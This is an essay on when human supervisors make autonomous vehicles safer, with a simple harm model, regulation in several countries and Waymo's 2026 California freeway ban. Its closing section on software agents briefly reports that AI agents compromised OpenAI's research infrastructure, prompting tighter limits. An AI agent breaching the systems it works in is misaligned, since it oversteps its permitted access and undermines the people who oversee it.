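Some American truckers' groups want to keep a person in the vehicle until independent evidence shows that nobody needs to be there. In 2023 the Teamsters union backed a California bill, AB 316, that would have required a trained operator in every autonomous vehicle over 10,000 pounds. Lawmakers could have considered lifting the requirement only after the state reported on the vehicles' safety, but the governor vetoed the bill. In August 2026 the union sued to repeal California's new rules for autonomous vehicles. Days later the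 state issued its first permits to test autonomous lorries, to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, says autonomous lorries have yet to show that they are safe at scale (Land Line, *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*). The groups' demand for evidence isn't unreasonable just because they have jobs to protect.

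California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bases the level of supervision on the vehicle's stage of development and the conditions it drives in. A company must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. The DMV can also restrict one part of a service without restricting the rest.

Waymo holds that its cars need no direct supervisor, and points to a crash record much better than human drivers have. Kalra and Groves made a more general case for this position in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They modelled what would happen if driverless cars went on sale when they were only 10% safer than the average human driver. In nearly all their scenarios, this saved more lives than waiting until the cars were almost perfect, because people kept dying in ordinary crashes during the wait.

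Cummings, writing about weapons, would move human control earlier, to physical tests and certification before use. In road transport, the same approach relies on tests, operating limits and an authority that can withdraw a vehicle from service.

### When a supervisor reduces harm

A simple test shows when a supervisor makes a system safer. Let f be the rate of dangerous failures without a supervisor, h the share of them that the supervisor catches in time, and e the rate of dangerous failures that the supervisor adds. With a supervisor, the rate becomes

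f(1 − h) + e

This is lower than f only if

h × f > e

The figures below are invented.

| Per million miles | Unreliable system | Reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures without a supervisor (f) | 10 | 1 |
| Share the supervisor catches (h) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Failures the supervisor adds (e) | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of supervision | 5 fewer failures | 0.7 more failures |

The supervisor of the reliable system catches a smaller share of failures because people stop watching a machine that rarely fails. But the supervisor may still brake for a harmless shadow or misjudge an ordinary junction, and the chance of these mistakes depends more on miles driven than on how often the system fails. If supervisors made fewer such mistakes as the system improved, supervision would remain worthwhile for longer.

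Waymo's early tests around Phoenix give rough real values. In about 6.1 million miles, 18 contacts happened, and Waymo estimated from simulations that trained operators prevented another 29. If all 47 count as failures, f was about 8 per million miles and h about 0.6, close to the invented figures for the unreliable system. But most of the contacts were minor, other drivers caused some of them, and the calculation includes any that the operators caused.

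The test is much harder for a supervisor to pass in Waymo's current service, whose cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Even if the software caused all of them, a supervisor who prevented 30% would eliminate only 0.2 crashes per million miles. To reduce injury crashes overall, the supervisor would have to cause fewer than one every 5 million miles.

With remote assistance, a person can catch only the failures that the car flags. If q is the share it flags and r the share of those that the assistant resolves correctly and in time, then

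h = q × r

If a car flags 20% of its dangerous failures and assistants resolve 90% of those, h is 0.18. Perfect assistants would raise h only to 0.2, whereas software that flagged 40% of the failures would double it to 0.36. The company would therefore gain far more by improving detection than by improving its staff.

Outsiders can't calculate h or e for any of these services. Senator Markey asked the companies for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, which would have helped in estimating e. Waymo declined, citing confidentiality. Aurora replied only that its staff do not operate the lorries. Zoox said its public crash reports would show any part its remote staff had played. Zoox's reply is more useful, but crash reports wouldn't cover a mistake that hurt nobody, such as the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

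### Severity, responsibility and consent

The test counts every dangerous failure equally. A supervisor who prevented six scraped bumpers and caused one collision with a child would pass it. Engineers can correct for this by multiplying each kind of failure by a measure of its harm, s:

Σ hᵢfᵢsᵢ > Σ eⱼsⱼ

Here i stands for the kinds of failure the system causes and j for those the supervisor adds. Somebody still has to decide how many broken arms are as bad as a death. The most severe failures influence the result most, but they are also the rarest, so engineers have the least data about them.

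The test also leaves out responsibility. People might want a supervisor so that someone can answer for what the machine does, even if the supervisor makes it no safer. This can be unfair to the supervisor. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they had little control over. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had some control and failed to use it, but Uber had left her alone in a car that would not warn her of an emergency.

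The test also leaves out whether the people at risk agreed to it. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, but a cyclist beside it hasn't accepted the risk. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, although their crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). If those trips replaced more dangerous human driving, the streets became safer overall, but a resident hit by one of the cars had no say in the change. Cyclists don't approve each human driver either, so it is fairer to require a public decision than each person's consent. Even a public decision can leave the people most affected with little influence, as in 2023, when California's regulators let Waymo and Cruise expand in San Francisco over the objections of city officials.

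### When supervision is necessary

Supervision can reduce harm without being necessary, and it can also fail to reduce harm enough. Suppose the public accepts at most 3 dangerous failures per million miles, and a supervisor has h = 0.6 and e = 1.

- If f is 1, the system is acceptable without a supervisor.
- If f is 4, it is unacceptable alone, but a supervisor brings the rate down to 2.6.
- If f is 10, a supervisor brings it down only to 5, so the system should not run even with one.

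In general, if L is the highest acceptable rate, a supervisor makes the difference between an unacceptable system and an acceptable one only when

L < f ≤ (L − e) / (1 − h)

In the example, f has to be more than 3 and no more than 5. Even in that range, the supervisor is unnecessary if another measure reduces the risk enough. Keeping the system off the roads it handles worst might lower f from 4 to 2. The five premises therefore don't quite establish their conclusion, which also requires that supervision reduces the risk enough and that operating limits, testing or remote assistance do not.

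This also shows a gap in the case for removing supervision wherever a system's record is better than that of human drivers. Such a record may show that f is acceptable, but not that a supervisor would be useless. With an f of 2.5, the supervisor in the example would still prevent 0.5 failures per million miles. Whether that justifies paying someone to sit in every car depends on the cost and on whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

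Requiring evidence before removing the supervisor raises a different problem. A supervised fleet's crash record measures f(1 − h) + e, not f, so a low figure may reflect good software or attentive supervisors. To estimate f, the company has to record every intervention and simulate what would have happened without it, as Waymo did in Phoenix. Independent experts would need access to those records to check the result. Without that access, a rule that keeps supervisors until there is independent evidence could keep them indefinitely.

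### Does any record belong to the machine alone?

Cummings argues that every self-driving company needs remote operators, who either interpret the world for the car or drive it from a distance. In her view, all self-driving is therefore human-assisted, and no company's record, including Waymo's, is evidence of how cars drive alone. She considers any claim that AI drives better than people false.

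Waymo gave a very different account the same month in its letter to Senator Markey, stressing that its cars may reject the advice they request. Ryan McNamara, who wrote the letter, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a whole flight, while Waymo's staff only answer requests. Cummings's description fits some other companies better. Zoox says its remote staff monitor its fleet, though they advise a car only when it requests help, and Tesla allows some remote driving.

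The car can reject advice and makes the final decision, but its safety may still depend on the advice it gets. In Austin, the Waymo could have rejected the wrong answer about the school bus but accepted it. If wrong advice can make a car more dangerous, good advice can presumably make it safer, and Waymo's safety record includes that benefit.

But Cummings goes too far when she concludes that no claim of better driving can be true. Remote advice that takes seconds to arrive can't stop a car from hitting someone who steps off the kerb, so most emergency braking must be credited to the software. Remote staff help with less urgent problems, for instance by suggesting a path round an obstacle. Waymo could measure that help by simulating what its cars would have done without each piece of advice.

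Even if Cummings is right about assistance, Waymo's record is evidence that cars can operate without a direct supervisor when help is available on request, because nobody was watching each car. A company that wanted to close its remote centres would need new evidence that cars can operate without that help, since Waymo's cars had it.

### What the law requires a person to do

Most current and planned rules require a person who can respond to a problem, rather than one who watches a driverless vehicle continuously.

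| Rules | Who | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer of a high-risk AI system | Understand its limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it |
| German road traffic law | Technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, switch it off and contact passengers after it stops |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | User-in-charge, in vehicles that need one | Take over on request |
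| British Automated Vehicles Act | Licensed operator, for other vehicles | Detect problems during a journey and respond to them |
| California DMV rules | Safety driver, in the first phase of testing | Watch the road and take over |
| California DMV rules | Remote staff | Advise or drive the vehicle, depending on their role and qualifications |

Article 14 of the AI Act has the most detailed list of abilities. It does not directly govern driverless cars, which the Act leaves to separate vehicle legislation, or weapons, because the Act excludes military uses. It does cover other safety software, such as programs that help manage road traffic. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context, and designers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The article sets no minimum success rate for overseers, so a system could provide every required control and still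 have a low h.

These duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including traffic management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

A 2021 German law introduced a technical supervisor for autonomous vehicles, who does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle must be able to reject a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, and must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it loses its connection. It may run only in areas that the authorities have approved. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. This background is well suited to diagnosing faults but may help less with judging traffic quickly.

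Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility from people in the vehicle to companies. A user-in-charge is not liable for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a proper request. The Act also supplies the standard missing from the fifth premise by requiring authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than requiring them to match the average driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

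California's new rules, released on 28 April 2026, distinguish remote drivers, who perform the driving task, from remote assistants, as FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* explains. Companies must be able to answer emergency services within 30 seconds. If local officials close an area, the company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes. Police can send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

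Light vehicles have to complete 50,000 test miles in each phase, and heavy lorries 500,000 miles before commercial service. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the injury crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles. Even 500,000 miles without one would lower that limit only to 6, which is above the 3.77 that Waymo uses as its human benchmark. Test miles can reveal gross faults, but the evidence of safety has to come mainly from the safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, which companies must also submit.

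A California bill, SB 1246, would also limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets under new DMV rules*. The limit should shorten queues like the one during the San Francisco power cut. It would do little about hazards the software has missed, because an assistant who waits for requests won't notice them, however few vehicles they monitor.

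International rules also emphasise evidence before release. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which sets vehicle standards well beyond Europe, voted on 24 June 2026 for the first international regulation of fully driverless systems. The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. A parallel text, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor their vehicles after release. In *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity".

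The UN rules are much vaguer about the role of people. According to UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a proposal to amend them, the regulation refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only one, remote termination. Proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would treat remote intervention as help with tactical decisions while the system continues to do all the driving, which is close to how Waymo describes its own service. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but warned against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

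The United States has no comparable federal requirement. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA invited comments on new guidance for automated driving, according to a summary filed with UNECE. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. The guidance may include a separate chapter on remote assistance and operational oversight, but it would be voluntary.

### Waymo's ban from California freeways

On 11 November 2026 the DMV used its power to restrict part of a service, barring Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways and calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how another tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer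 swerved in front of it to slow it down. After the ban, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued to serve ordinary streets.

Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, and Waymo's overall record remained far better than that of human drivers. But Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so it could not have justified driverless service on them. A better record than human drivers have is a reason to remove supervision only in the conditions that record covers.

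A supervisor in the car might well have helped. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May. He says he saw the signs, the lights and the police in the distance while the car sped up. If his account is right, an untrained person could recognise the danger but could not take over. Waymo says it will continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. This is a sensible use of supervision because the failures are known, people can recognise them and the software has not reliably avoided them.

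The case also shows the weakness of relying on the power to withdraw a system. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled its software in June, after more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*, and the problem returned within months. A regulator can withdraw a system only after it learns of a failure, and road workers were in danger in the meantime. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it reopens the freeways. Requiring that evidence before the July return might have prevented the November incidents.

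### Software agents

Software agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, raise similar questions. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that among tasks that would take a person an estimated 4–8 hours, over half of its agents' successes in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and uncertain cases were left out. An intervention does not prove that the agent would have failed, since the researcher may have changed the goal, but OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering. Researchers can often stop to check a result, which a driver at motorway speed cannot do, so h may be higher for this work. But they can't check everything closely, because by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. After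 discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI also tightened the limits on what they could do by shutting down the service it used for training and restoring it with significant new restrictions.
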